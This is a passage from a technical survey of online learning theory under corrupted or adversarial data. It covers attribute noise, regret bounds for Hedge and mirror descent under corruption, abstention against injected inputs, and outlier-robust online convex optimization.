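A majority vote can correct random label flips, but it may fail under attribute noise, because the learner no longer knows which input a label belongs to. Goldman and Sloan (1991), in *The Difficulty of Random Attribute Noise*, studied rules that require each of several attributes to have a specific value. If every attribute flips with the same probability, a learner can tolerate any rate below one half, even without knowing the rate. They found that if each attribute has its own rate, random noise is nearly as harmful as malicious noise.

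In general, no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the attributes' unknown noise rates may exceed 2ε. Two situations that produce identical data show why. Let A and B be attributes that differ in 10% of true inputs. In the first situation, the label equals A, and the records of A are wrong 10% of the time while those of B are exact. In the second, the label equals B, and the records of B are wrong 10% of the time while those of A are exact. In both, the learner sees two attributes that each match the label 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the true values of A and B differ, any prediction is wrong in one of the two situations, so every rule has an error of at least 5% in one of them.

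Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020), in *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, describe two ways around the problem. Efficient algorithms exist for such rules if the learner knows the noise rates, because it can then tell the two situations apart. Otherwise, the learner could output a short list of rules that includes an accurate one, here A and B. The paper shows how to do this for rules that combine a few attributes, under an independence assumption on the true inputs. For majority votes over half of the attributes, however, the list must be exponentially long. The difficulty also depends on whether the learner must predict from true or faulty inputs. If future inputs pass through the same faulty recording, A and B predict the label equally well, so the learner can use either.

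### Arbitrary labels and infinite classes

The bound for weighted majority becomes infinite when N does, although some infinite classes have finite mistake bounds. Whether a class has one depends on its Littlestone dimension, which is the greatest number of mistakes an adversary can force while some rule in the class still fits every label. For a finite class, this dimension is at most log₂ N. Littlestone gave an algorithm that never makes more mistakes on clean data than the dimension of the class.

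When labels may be false, the usual measure is regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved that the optimal regret over T rounds for a class of Littlestone dimension d is of order √(dT) (*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, 2021). Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz had come within a factor of √(log T) of this in 2009. For a million rounds and d = 10, the optimal regret is about 3,162 mistakes, ignoring constants.

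This guarantee suits heavy corruption. With 100,000 false labels, it allows about 103,000 mistakes against the observed labels, while weighted majority with 1,024 rules and halved weights allows about 241,000. With 1,000 false labels, it allows more mistakes than weighted majority, about 4,200 compared with 2,434, because its √(dT) term does not shrink when there is little corruption.

### Correct labels on misleading inputs

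An adversary can force an online learner to make unlimited mistakes without falsifying any data. For example, threshold rules on the numbers from 0 to 1 label everything above some cut-off as positive. The adversary always asks about the middle of the range where the cut-off might still lie. Either label is consistent with some cut-off, so the adversary can make every prediction wrong. The Littlestone dimension of these rules is therefore infinite, even though their VC dimension is 1 and random inputs would cause few mistakes.

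In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) let the learner abstain instead of predicting one of the two labels. Most inputs come from a fixed distribution D, but an adversary may inject any number of others, all correctly labelled, without revealing which they are. An abstention counts as an error only if the input came from D, whereas a wrong prediction always counts. In medical diagnosis, for example, a system could refer unusual patients to a doctor instead of guessing.

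For thresholds, the learner can predict when all the rules consistent with past labels agree, and abstain otherwise. It then never errs, and over T rounds it abstains on at most 2 log T genuine inputs on average, or about 28 when T is one million. Abstentions are rare because injected inputs can only narrow the range where the rules disagree, and after many genuine inputs a new one rarely falls in that range.

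For more complex classes, this rule abstains too often. If the learner knows D, Goel and colleagues measure uncertainty more finely, by the probability that k fresh inputs from D could still receive every possible combination of labels. The learner abstains if this probability would stay at 60% or more of its current value under either label for the current input. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the probability higher, so a wrong prediction cuts the probability to 60% or less of its value, which can't happen many times. For a class of VC dimension d, their bounds over T rounds are d² log T wrong predictions and 6d abstentions on genuine inputs. With d = 2 and a million rounds, that is about 55 and 12. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected inaccuracies in the original arguments and gave a first extension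 to randomly flipped labels, for thresholds only.

A learner that does not know D does much worse. Goel and colleagues obtained a combined error of order √(T log T) for classes of VC dimension 1, and Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that some of these classes force an error of at least order √T. For example, with a million rounds, their adversary divides the rounds into about 1,000 blocks, each with its own source of inputs. One source, chosen at random, is the genuine distribution, and the adversary injects the inputs in all the other blocks. The learner cannot tell which block is genuine, so each abstention has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as an error. Positive labels are rare enough that a prediction is wrong about as often, so the learner makes on the order of 1,000 errors whether it predicts or abstains.

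*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) showed that every class of finite VC dimension is still learnable without knowing the distribution D if the adversary fixes its injections in advance. The paper's algorithm can keep both kinds of error to about T^(3/4). It does so for linear classifiers even against an adversary that adapts to the learner, and Edelman and Goel achieve T^(2/3) for linear classifiers in the plane.

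*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) also allows arbitrary labels. The method uses brackets, which are pairs of rules where one labels an input positive only if the other does too. A bracket predicts where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. The learner follows a bracket chosen at random in proportion to its weight and reduces the weight of every bracket that predicts wrongly, much as in weighted majority. Over T rounds, abstentions on genuine inputs and mistakes beyond those of the best rule can both be of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 in a million rounds before logarithmic and class-dependent factors. If all labels are correct, both can be of order √T.

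Montasser's guarantee holds against adaptive adversaries and covers linear classifiers in any number of dimensions and neural networks with threshold units. It requires that a limited number of simple brackets enclose every rule in the class. Yu and Blanchard's question of whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against an adaptive adversary therefore remains open.

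## What does corruption cost when every option's loss is visible?

Weighted majority's guarantees hold for any sequence of labels, including those in which no expert ever takes a clear lead. Random losses are easier because, if one expert is better than the others on average, its lead grows steadily and the learner's regret eventually stops growing. Amir and colleagues worked out how much of this advantage remains under corruption.

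Let Δ be the gap in mean loss between the best of the N experts and the runner-up, and let $p_t(i)$ be the share of its weight that the learner puts on expert i in round t. Let R be the learner's average pseudo-regret on the clean losses, and let W be the total weight it puts on experts other than the best one, summed over all rounds. Each unit of that weight adds at least Δ to R, so R ≥ ΔW.

Their algorithm is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, which extends weighted majority to losses between 0 and 1. The shares are

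$$p_t(i) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}},$$

where $L_{t-1}(i)$ is expert i's total observed loss before round t and η is the step size. With η = 0.05, an expert whose total loss is 46 higher than the leader's gets a tenth of the leader's share.

### The proof for a known gap

If the learner knows Δ, the proof takes four steps:

1. For any observed losses between −1 and 1, however they arose, a standard theorem limits Hedge's regret on those losses. The limit is (log N)/η plus η times the sum of all squared losses, each weighted by the learner's trust in that expert.
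2. Subtracting the best expert's loss from every expert's loss in the same round changes neither the shares nor the regret. The best expert's loss becomes zero and every other squared loss is at most 1, so the weighted sum is at most W, and therefore at most R/Δ.
3. The clean regret exceeds the observed regret by at most 2C. Hence

$$R \le \frac{\log N}{\eta} + 2C + \frac{\eta}{\Delta}\,R.$$

4. Now R appears on both sides. With η = Δ/2 the last term is R/2, and solving for R gives

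$$R \le \frac{4\log N}{\Delta} + 4C.$$

Step 4 is a self-bounding argument because it bounds the regret by a term that the regret itself bounds. The proof doesn't require the observed losses to be random, so corruption enters only once, through the 2C term.

For N = 10, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the bound is 92 + 4,000 = 4,092 for any number of rounds. Using a smaller step size, η = Δ/10, in the inequality from step 3 lowers the bound to about 2,478.

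### The least that corruption must cost

When regret is measured on the clean losses, no learner can avoid regret proportional to the corruption budget C. Suppose one expert has a loss of 0 in every round and the other a loss of 1, and a coin toss decides which is which. In the first C rounds the adversary changes both losses to 0, which uses 1 unit of budget per round. The learner cannot tell which expert is better, so on average it puts half its weight on the wrong one and incurs regret of C/2 over those rounds.

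A smaller gap does not help the learner, because the adversary can hide it for longer. In the running example, the learner loses 900 to the spread-out attack, so the best possible guarantee is between 900 and 2,478.

### A step size that needs neither Δ nor C

The learner rarely knows the gap. Amir and colleagues showed that it can instead use a step that shrinks over time, $\eta_t = \sqrt{\log N / t}$, applied in each round to the total past loss. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, had already proved that a step twice this size works on clean data. Their bound of (4 log N + 25)/Δ comes to 342 in the example.

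The shrinking step works because the learner commits to an expert at about the time the evidence becomes reliable. After t clean rounds, the best expert leads by about Δt. Multiplying this lead by the step gives Δ√(t log N), which reaches log N when t = log N/Δ². Each inferior expert then has about 1/N of the leader's weight, so together they hold roughly half of the trust. For any Δ, the best expert's lead also takes on the order of log N/Δ² rounds to stand out from the noise. In the example, log N/Δ² is about 230 rounds. By round 920, the nine inferior experts together hold only about 8% of the trust.

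A constant step of √(log N/T), the usual choice when the learner knows the horizon, makes the learner react too slowly. Mourtada and Gaïffas considered the easiest case, in which one expert always has loss 0 and the others always have loss 1. With ten experts and a million rounds, the step is about 0.0015, so after 1,000 rounds each losing expert still has 22% of the leader's weight. The regret is of order √(T log N), the same as in the worst case. Restarting Hedge at doubling intervals, a common way to handle an unknown horizon, has the same problem because each restart discards what the learner has learned.

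A changing step complicates the proof for corrupted losses by adding a term to the bound in step 1. This term depends on the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread across the options. Amir and colleagues proved that this term, too, is at most a fraction of the regret plus a quantity of order log N/Δ. The self-bounding step therefore still works, and R is of order log N/Δ + C.

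The constants are large, however. Their proof gives a bound of 1,744 log N/Δ + 32C, or about 72,000 in the example. Hedge's ordinary worst-case bound, plus 2C for the shift to clean losses, is about 3,900 for a million rounds. Hedge's bound grows with T and theirs does not, so theirs becomes smaller after about 1.4 billion rounds.

### Why mirror descent recovers slowly

Hedge with a shrinking step is an instance of follow the regularized leader (FTRL). In every round, FTRL goes back to the whole record and picks the shares that minimize past loss plus a penalty for concentrating trust. A closely related method, online mirror descent, starts from the current shares and adjusts them for the newest loss only. With a constant step and an entropy penalty, both produce exactly the same shares. With a changing step, they weight expert i as follows:

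$$\text{FTRL: } \exp\Big(-\eta_t \sum_{s<t} \ell_s(i)\Big), \qquad \text{mirror descent: } \exp\Big(-\sum_{s<t} \eta_s\, \ell_s(i)\Big).$$

Mirror descent weights each loss by the step size of the round in which it arrived. Because the step size shrinks over time, early losses always count more than later ones. This does little harm on clean data, where Amir and colleagues proved that the regret of mirror descent is within logarithmic factors of log N/Δ. But an adversary that corrupts the first C rounds falsifies the losses that count most.

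Suppose two experts have a gap of 0.1, and an adversary with a budget of 1,000 gives the better one a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0 in each of the first 1,000 rounds. Under FTRL, the worse expert then leads by 1,000. Each uncorrupted round reduces this lead by 0.1 on average, so the better expert catches up after 10,000 more rounds, by which time the learner's regret is roughly 1,100. Under mirror descent with a step of 1/√t, the corrupted rounds give the worse expert a weighted lead of about 62. An uncorrupted round reduces that lead by only 0.1/√t on average, which is 0.001 by round 10,000. The better expert catches up near round 120,000, by which time the regret is roughly 12,000.

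In general, FTRL needs about C/Δ rounds to recover and mirror descent needs about C/Δ². Each of those rounds can add as much as Δ to the regret, so the regret is of order C for FTRL and C/Δ for mirror descent. Amir and colleagues proved the C/Δ lower bound for mirror descent with any step size proportional to 1/√t whose constant does not depend on C or Δ, except when Δ is exponentially small in √C.

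They also simulated this attack with two experts, coin-flip losses and gaps of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.4. Without corruption, mirror descent had lower regret than FTRL. When the adversary corrupted the early rounds, FTRL did far better, and mirror descent's regret rose as the gap shrank, as the theory predicts. The simulations cover only this attack, which is known from the theory to be bad for mirror descent, so they do not show how the two methods compare under other kinds of corruption.

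Mirror descent with a shrinking step has a similar weakness. Orabona and Pál showed in 2018 that its regret can grow in proportion to T when an adversary chooses all the losses. Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging*, explain that an expert's share can fall so close to zero that it takes very long to recover. They proposed mixing in a little of the starting point, which gives every expert an equal share, after each round. For Hedge, this can mean raising every weight to the power $\eta_{t+1}/\eta_t$, which rescales old losses to the current step. Mirror descent then gives the same shares as FTRL, so the guarantee of Amir and colleagues also applies to it.

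### When the learner incurs the corrupted losses

Ito instead measured regret on the corrupted losses. If the adversary hides the best expert by giving all experts the same loss in the corrupted rounds, the learner incurs no regret in those rounds by following the wrong one. To cause regret, the adversary has to leave some difference between the experts, and that difference helps the learner find the best one.

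As a result, regret grows only with the square root of the budget. Ito's bound is of order

$$\frac{\log N}{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{C\log N}{\Delta}},$$

and Hedge with a shrinking step achieves it without knowing Δ or C. In the example the square-root term is about 152 before constants, compared with the budget of 1,000.

A two-phase argument like that of Mourtada and Gaïffas explains the square root. Corruption can reduce the best expert's observed lead by at most 2C, or 2,000, while the clean lead grows by 0.1 per round. From round 40,000 on, the clean lead is at least 4,000, so corruption can hide at most half of it, and Hedge soon concentrates on the best expert. Before then, the worst-case regret bound of √(t log N) applies, which is about 303 for t = 40,000. The length of this first phase is proportional to C/Δ, so its regret bound is proportional to √(C log N/Δ), which is the corruption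 term.

Ito also proved the bound, with smaller constants, for algorithms that set their step size according to how much the experts' losses have varied. One such algorithm, by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, has regret of at most about 1,235 on the corrupted losses in the example if corruption lowers the observed regret by the full 2C. Adding another 2C gives a bound of about 3,235 on the regret for the clean losses.

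To show that no algorithm can do substantially better, Ito constructed an attack that shrinks the gap without closing it. In the example, the adversary reduces the gap from 0.1 to

$$\Delta' = \sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log N}{C}} \approx 0.015$$

for C/Δ = 10,000 rounds, which uses about 850 units of its budget. At the smaller gap, finding the best expert takes about log N/Δ′² rounds, which is again 10,000. The learner therefore loses about 0.015 per round for the whole period, or 152 in total. With a wider gap it would find the best expert sooner, and with a narrower one each round would cost it less. (The proof guarantees only 1/256 of this figure, so it settles how regret grows but not how large it is.) A similar construction gives Ito a lower bound for bandits.

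The same attack shows how regret can grow with the square root of C on the corrupted losses but linearly with C on the clean losses. Over the 10,000 rounds, the learner puts up to 10,000 units of weight on the wrong option. Each unit adds 0.015 to the regret on the corrupted losses, for a total of 152. On the clean losses, each unit adds 0.1, for a total of 1,000, which equals C.

Ito points out that the square root is the first theoretical evidence that Hedge withstands corruption better than follow the leader, which always chooses the expert with the lowest total loss so far. An adversary can predict that choice. With two experts, it can give the current leader a loss of 1 and the other expert a loss of 0 for C rounds, so that the lead keeps changing. Follow the leader then loses about C, while each expert loses only about C/2, so its regret is about 500 for a budget of 1,000. Hedge weights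 the two experts almost equally and loses little more than either one.

### Where else the square root appears

If $R_0$ is the best achievable regret without corruption, Ito's bound has the form $R_0 + \sqrt{C R_0}$. Ito asked whether similar bounds hold for other problems, such as online convex optimization, in which the learner chooses a point and its loss is a convex function of that point. *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2022) showed that they do for general convex losses, where the bound is the rate for clean random data plus a term of order √C. It used a version of FTRL and measured regret on the corrupted losses. *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) obtained such a bound for mirror descent too, so the weakness Amir and colleagues found does not appear in every setting.

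In repeated games, an opponent who departs from an agreed algorithm acts much like a corrupting adversary, because the opponent's choices determine the player's losses. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, studied two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the players' total departures from the algorithm are $C_x$ and $C_y$, and each has m actions, the first player's regret is of order

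$$\sqrt{(\log m + C_x + C_y)\log m} + C_x.$$

For m = 10, an opponent's departures of 1,000 add only about 48 to the regret of a player who follows the algorithm, ignoring constants. The player's own departures of 1,000 would add about 1,048. An opponent's departures change the losses the player actually incurs, so they fall under the square root, as in Ito's setting. The player's own departures are direct losses that no algorithm can learn to avoid. Each player therefore has a reason to follow the algorithm even when the other does not.

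The square-root corruption term depends on how often the clean losses take extreme values. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) replaces the limit of 1 on each loss with a limit θ on the average squared loss, which allows rare but very large losses. The algorithm does not need θ as an input, and its corruption term is still a square root, √(Cθ log(NT)/Δ).

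Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, went further and limited only the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. The corruption term is then of order

$$\Big(\frac{\theta C}{\Delta}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}} (\log N)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}},$$

and they proved a matching lower bound. For ε = 1 this is the square root again, and as ε approaches 0 it becomes nearly linear in C. With θ = 1 and the other numbers as before, the term is 152 for ε = 1 and about 613 for ε = 1/2.

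Corruption increases regret more here because the learner takes longer to identify a bad expert when large losses are rare. An expert with a loss of 10 once in 100 rounds has a mean loss of 0.1, and so does one with a loss of 100 once in 1,000 rounds. The learner has to wait about ten times as long to identify the second expert, and an adversary that shrinks the gap early on makes the wait longer still. Shibukawa and Ito's optimal algorithm needs ε and θ as inputs. The bound for their version that works without them has log(NT) in place of log N. It is not known whether any algorithm can avoid this extra dependence on T while staying near-optimal for fully adversarial losses.

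## What if the corrupted rounds can be arbitrarily extreme?

The simplest bounds for expert advice assume that every loss lies between 0 and 1, which limits the damage a corrupted round can do. Many real measurements have no such limit. If a broken sensor reports a temperature of 5,000 degrees, a forecasting program that learns from squared errors records a loss of about 25 million.

Online convex optimization covers such problems. The learner's point $w_t$, which might hold the coefficients of a forecasting formula, comes from a convex set. After choosing it, the learner sees the loss function $f_t$ and the gradient $g_t$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest at $w_t$. Online gradient descent takes a step the other way:

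$$w_{t+1} = \Pi(w_t - \eta_t g_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size and Π returns a point that has left the set to the nearest point inside it. If the set has diameter D and no gradient is longer than G, the regret is of order GD√T, as Liu (2025) recalls in *Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*. Convexity also limits the regret in any single round, because $f_t(w_t) - f_t(u) \le \langle g_t, w_t - u\rangle$ for every fixed point u. A round with a gradient of length x therefore adds at most Dx.

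### One gradient can slow all later learning

The learner seldom knows G in advance, so many practical methods set the step size from the gradients they have received. One common choice is

$$\eta_t = \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\sum_{s\le t}\|g_s\|^2}}.$$

Suppose the set is the interval from 0 to 1 and every clean loss is w, so the best point is 0 and every clean gradient is 1. After 100 rounds the learner is at 0 with a step size of about 0.07. An adversary then inserts a gradient of −1,000. The sum of squared gradients jumps from 100 to 1,000,100 and the step size falls to about 0.0007, but the outlier still moves the learner to 0.71. Each clean round then moves it back by only 0.0007, so the return takes about 1,000 rounds and adds about 354 to the regret. With step sizes based on the clean gradients alone, the return would take about ten rounds. An outlier ten times as large would add about ten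 times as much regret.

Extreme values are much less harmful when they are random. Liu studied gradients with heavy-tailed noise, whose variance may be infinite, and proved that ordinary gradient descent still has the best possible average regret on a bounded set. If the noise has a finite moment of order p, for some p between 1 and 2, the regret over T rounds grows as $T^{1/p}$. For p = 1.5 and a million rounds, that is about 10,000 before constants, compared with 1,000 for √T. But this guarantee requires the errors to average out to zero, which may not happen when an adversary chooses them.

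### Robust regret and the top-k filter

To measure performance when outliers can have any size, van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, defined the robust regret

$$R_T(u, S) = \sum_{t\in S} \big(f_t(w_t) - f_t(u)\big),$$

where S is the set of clean rounds. At most k rounds are outliers, and the learner doesn't know which. Outlier rounds do not count at all, whereas clean regret in the bandit model counts the true rewards of corrupted rounds. This makes sense for a sensor glitch, which may have no true loss behind it. From here on, G is the length of the longest clean gradient, and a useful bound may depend on G but not on the size of the outliers.

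Their top-k filter sits in front of an ordinary algorithm such as gradient descent and decides which rounds it learns from:

1. Keep a list of the k + 1 largest gradient lengths so far, starting with zeros.
2. When a gradient arrives that is longer than the smallest entry, put its length on the list in place of that entry.
3. If the gradient is more than twice as long as the smallest entry now on the list, drop the round. Otherwise pass it on.

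With k = 1 and gradients of length 1, 1, 100, 1 and 100, the filter works as follows.

| Round | Gradient length | List after update | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | drop |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | pass |
| 3 | 100 | 1, 100 | 2 | drop |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 100 | 2 | pass |
| 5 | 100 | 100, 100 | 200 | pass |

The filter drops round 1 only because the list still contains a zero. It drops the outlier in round 3 but lets an identical one through in round 5, because k = 1 allowed for too few outliers. If there were at most one outlier, one of the two gradients of length 100 would have to be clean, so the learner could not ignore gradients of that length. The limit of 200 also never decreases, so later outliers up to that length get through.

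When k is correct, the filter adds only order k to the regret. The proof has three steps:

1. No gradient that passes is longer than 2G. The list has k + 1 entries and at most k of them come from outliers, so the smallest entry is at most G.
2. The base algorithm's usual regret bound, for gradients of length up to 2G, covers all the rounds that pass. Up to k of these may be outliers. The algorithm may have beaten u by as much as 2DG in each, and those gains do not count towards robust regret. Removing them adds at most 2DGk.
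3. The filter also drops some clean rounds. Once k + 1 gradients with lengths between G/2 and G have arrived, every entry on the list exceeds G/2, so the limit exceeds G and the filter drops no more clean rounds. It therefore drops at most k + 1 clean rounds in this range. By the same reasoning it drops at most k + 1 with lengths between G/4 and G/2, and so on. Together they add at most D(k + 1)(G + G/2 + G/4 + …) = 2DG(k + 1).

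The total is at most 4DG(k + 1) on top of the base algorithm's bound. The filter's limit needs the factor of two because without it, when k = 1, clean gradients of length 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and so on would all exceed the limit, and the learner would never learn anything.

With gradient descent as the base algorithm, the bound is

$$R_T(u,S) \le 2DG\big(\sqrt{T} + 2k + \sqrt{k} + 2\big).$$

For a million rounds, 1,000 outliers and D = G = 1, this is about 6,067, compared with 2,004 with no outliers. The learner can tolerate on the order of √T outliers before its regret grows at a faster rate. Van Erven and colleagues also considered running a separate learner for every possible set of clean rounds and combining the learners with an expert-advice algorithm. Even if that were computationally feasible, it would add regret of order √(kT log(T/k)), or about 83,000 in this example.

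### Outliers that look normal

No algorithm can avoid regret proportional to k. To prove this, van Erven and colleagues let the learner choose a number w between −D/2 and D/2, and let a fair coin decide in each round whether the loss is Gw or −Gw. The adversary tosses another fair coin to decide whether the outliers are all the Gw rounds or all the −Gw rounds among the first k. The remaining clean rounds among those k, roughly k/2 of them, all have the same sign, so one end of the interval has a loss of −DG/2 in each. The learner can't predict the tosses, so its average loss is zero. Its expected robust regret is therefore DGk/4, or 250 in the example.

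In this proof, the learner sees independent tosses of the same coin throughout, and the adversary inserts nothing unusual. Knowing that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) would therefore not help the learner.

Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, do not remove the linear cost either. They reduce the regret of gradient descent on clean data from order √T to order log T, but outliers still add order k, and a similar lower bound matches this. Only about log T outliers are then harmless. (In that proof the first k losses follow a different pattern from the later ones, so it does not rule out a better result for losses that are both strongly convex and i.i.d.)

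When a constant share of the rounds are outliers, the learner must be able to recognize them to avoid linear regret. Van Erven and colleagues proved that this is possible when the gradients are i.i.d. and the outliers are exactly those whose length is above the p-quantile. For p = 0.9, the longest 10% are outliers. The learner knows p but not the cut-off length $G_p$.

Their second filter estimates the cut-off from past gradients and sets its limit slightly below the estimate. The caution is necessary because a single enormous outlier could ruin the base algorithm for good. The price is that the filter drops some clean gradients just below the true cut-off. As the estimate improves, it drops fewer of them, and the extra regret is at most

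$$D G_p\Big(4\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,T\ln T} + \tfrac{13}{3}(\ln T)^2 + 3\Big).$$

With p = 0.9, a million rounds and $D = G_p = 1$, there are about 100,000 outliers and the extra regret is at most about 7,100. The top-k filter's bound for that many outliers is about 400,000.

The result also holds for some data that are not i.i.d. In classification, for example, an adversary may choose the labels as long as the inputs are i.i.d. and the outliers are the rounds with the largest inputs. Such conditions fit faulty sensors and naturally heavy-tailed data better than deliberate attacks, since an attacker can keep its false data within the normal range.

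### When the learner can move without limit

On a bounded set, corruption that stays within the normal range does little harm even without a filter. If the learner receives $\tilde g_t$ instead of the true gradient $g_t$, its regret changes by at most the set's diameter D times the sum of the differences $\|g_t - \tilde g_t\|$. But many applications, including ordinary logistic regression, put no limit on the coefficients, so D is infinite. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) showed that even a little corruption can be disastrous in this setting.

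On an unbounded domain, the learner aims for regret of order ‖u‖G√T, up to logarithmic factors, where ‖u‖ is the comparison point's distance from the origin. It has to reach distant points quickly without risking much if the best point is nearby. Standard algorithms do this by a kind of betting, in which they start with a small stake, add each round's gain or subtract its loss, and choose a point whose distance from the origin is some fraction of the current total. A run of gradients in the same direction makes both the total and this distance grow exponentially.

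Zhang and Cutkosky tested one such algorithm on the loss |w − 1| for 400 rounds and reversed the sign of the gradient in rounds 300 to 319. Before the attack, the true gradients pulled the learner back whenever it went past 1. The reversed gradients pushed it further out and also counted as gains, so it increased its bets. The learner moved exponentially far from 1, and its regret rose sharply. When they raised the number of reversed gradients k from 20 to 70, setting T = k² rounds, the ratio of corrupted to uncorrupted regret grew. On a bounded set, k = √T outliers would change only the constant in the regret bound.

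This measure of corruption covers both isolated outliers and small errors in many rounds. It uses a number k such that at most k gradients are wrong by G or more, and the errors, each capped at G, add up to at most kG. Either the number of corrupted rounds or the total error divided by G can serve as k.

The repair first clips the gradients, shortening any gradient longer than G to length G. This never moves a gradient further from the true one. Clipping alone would not have stopped the attack in the experiment, because the reversed gradients had normal length. After clipping, the corruption can still add regret of order $kG \max_t \|w_t\|$, and $\max_t \|w_t\|$ could be exponential in T.

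The algorithm therefore also charges the learner for moving far out. The total charge must be at least about $kG\max_t\|w_t\|$, to cancel the damage, but the same charge applied to the fixed point u must total only about kG‖u‖. A constant charge per unit of distance cannot do both. If it is high enough to cancel one brief excursion, it costs far too much when u pays it in all T rounds. The charge that Zhang and Cutkosky used is, apart from a small constant in the denominator,

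$$kG\,\frac{\|w_t\|^p}{\big(\sum_{s\le t}\|w_s\|^p\big)^{1-1/p}}, \qquad p = \ln T.$$

For a million rounds, p is about 13.8, so the largest distances dominate the sum. When a learner moves far beyond its previous maximum distance to a distance M, the penalty for that round is about kGM. If it later returns to half that distance, the penalty per round is less than a ten-thousandth as large. If it stays at M, the per-round penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds it has spent there, so the total grows only logarithmically with T.

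The resulting regret is of order

$$\|u\|\,G\,\big(\sqrt{T} + k\big)$$

up to logarithmic factors and a small constant, and a lower bound matches it. This is the rate for bounded sets with ‖u‖ in place of D. Treating the charge as just another unknown loss would have given ‖u‖Gk√T, which for T = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000 is 500 times larger. The algorithm avoids this because it knows the charge before it moves. If the origin stands for a default action, the regret against that default stays constant however large k is, as long as the algorithm knows k and G.

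### The price of not knowing G

If the learner doesn't know G, it can't clip at the longest gradient so far, because one outlier could raise the limit arbitrarily high. Zhang and Cutkosky start with a low limit and double it only after k + 1 gradients have exceeded it. A received gradient longer than 2G must be wrong by more than G, so there are at most k of these, and the limit can't rise above 4G unless it started above that. The method stores only a counter and the current limit, whereas the top-k filter stores k + 1 lengths. However, it clips some clean gradients while the limit is still too low. With a starting limit of 1, G = 100 and k = 1,000, this can happen in up to about 10,000 rounds.

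The learner also can't set a charge proportional to kG. The algorithm adds a charge that grows with the square of the distance, which eventually outgrows kG‖w‖ whatever G is. A simplified calculation shows the cost. If the squared charge totals k‖w‖², the damage it fails to cancel is at most

$$\max_{w}\big(kG\|w\| - k\|w\|^2\big) = \frac{kG^2}{4},$$

while the comparison point pays k‖u‖². The actual algorithm applies the squared charge only in selected rounds, such as those where the learner's distance passes a doubling threshold, and its extra regret is of order (‖u‖² + G²)k.

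This extra term can far exceed the rest of the bound. With ‖u‖ = 1, G = 100, k = 1,000 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for known G is 200,000 and the extra term is about 10 million. Another setting of the same algorithm reduces the extra term to about 1.1 million but introduces k²‖u‖², which is worse for distant comparison points. Even on clean data, the bound for a learner that does not know G must include an extra ‖u‖² + G². Whether corruption must multiply this by k is an open question.

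### Learning without a limit on the number of outliers

These methods all need a limit on the amount of corruption, C. So does the algorithm in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026), which infers an expert's goals from the expert's choices, because its step size depends on an upper limit for C. The paper's analysis counts regret only on rounds with legitimate feedback, and corruption adds a term of order C to a bound that does not grow with the number of rounds, T.

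Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, avoided this requirement for strongly convex losses. Instead of dropping suspicious rounds, their algorithm replaces each loss f with

$$-a\log\big(e^{-f/a} + b\big),$$

where a and b are positive constants, and runs gradient descent on the result. This multiplies the original gradient by $e^{-f/a}/(b + e^{-f/a})$. With a = b = 1, the factor is 0.5 for a loss of 0 and about 0.00005 for a loss of 10. A larger outlier thus has a longer gradient but a much smaller weight, and the weight shrinks fast enough to keep the product bounded.

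Regret is measured against the best point of each clean round rather than a single fixed point. On a bounded set, it is of order √(VT) + k, where V is the total distance the best point moves. The published version, *Dynamic Regret in Outlier-Oblivious Online Optimization using Nonconvex Robust Losses* (Barik, Krishna and Tan, 2026), describes this bound as matching the known lower bound, and the result for unbounded sets as tight up to logarithmic factors.

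The constants weaken the guarantee, though. A factor of $1 + b\,e^{B/a}$ multiplies the whole bound, where B is the largest clean loss. This factor is about 22,000 when a = b = 1 and B = 10. Raising a reduces it but increases other constants. The corruption term also grows with how far the adversary can shift the best point of a corrupted round.

Barik and colleagues compared their algorithm with plain gradient descent and the top-k filter on regression over 100,000 rounds and classification over 10,000. They ran one version of the filter with the true number of outliers and another with three quarters of that number. Without outliers, their algorithm had by far the highest regret, because it also discounts the large clean losses at the start. Its regret stayed roughly the same with up to $T^{2/3}$ outliers (about 2,150 in regression and 460 in classification), while the other methods became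 much worse. With a quarter of the rounds corrupted, the regret of every method kept growing.

The corrupted labels in these tests were either reversed or random numbers between 0 and 1, so they were not extreme. A filter that uses only gradient length has trouble with such outliers. The tests do not show how the methods compare on the enormous outliers that the top-k filter was built to stop.

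## Why does a small budget defeat standard bandit algorithms, and what was the first repair?

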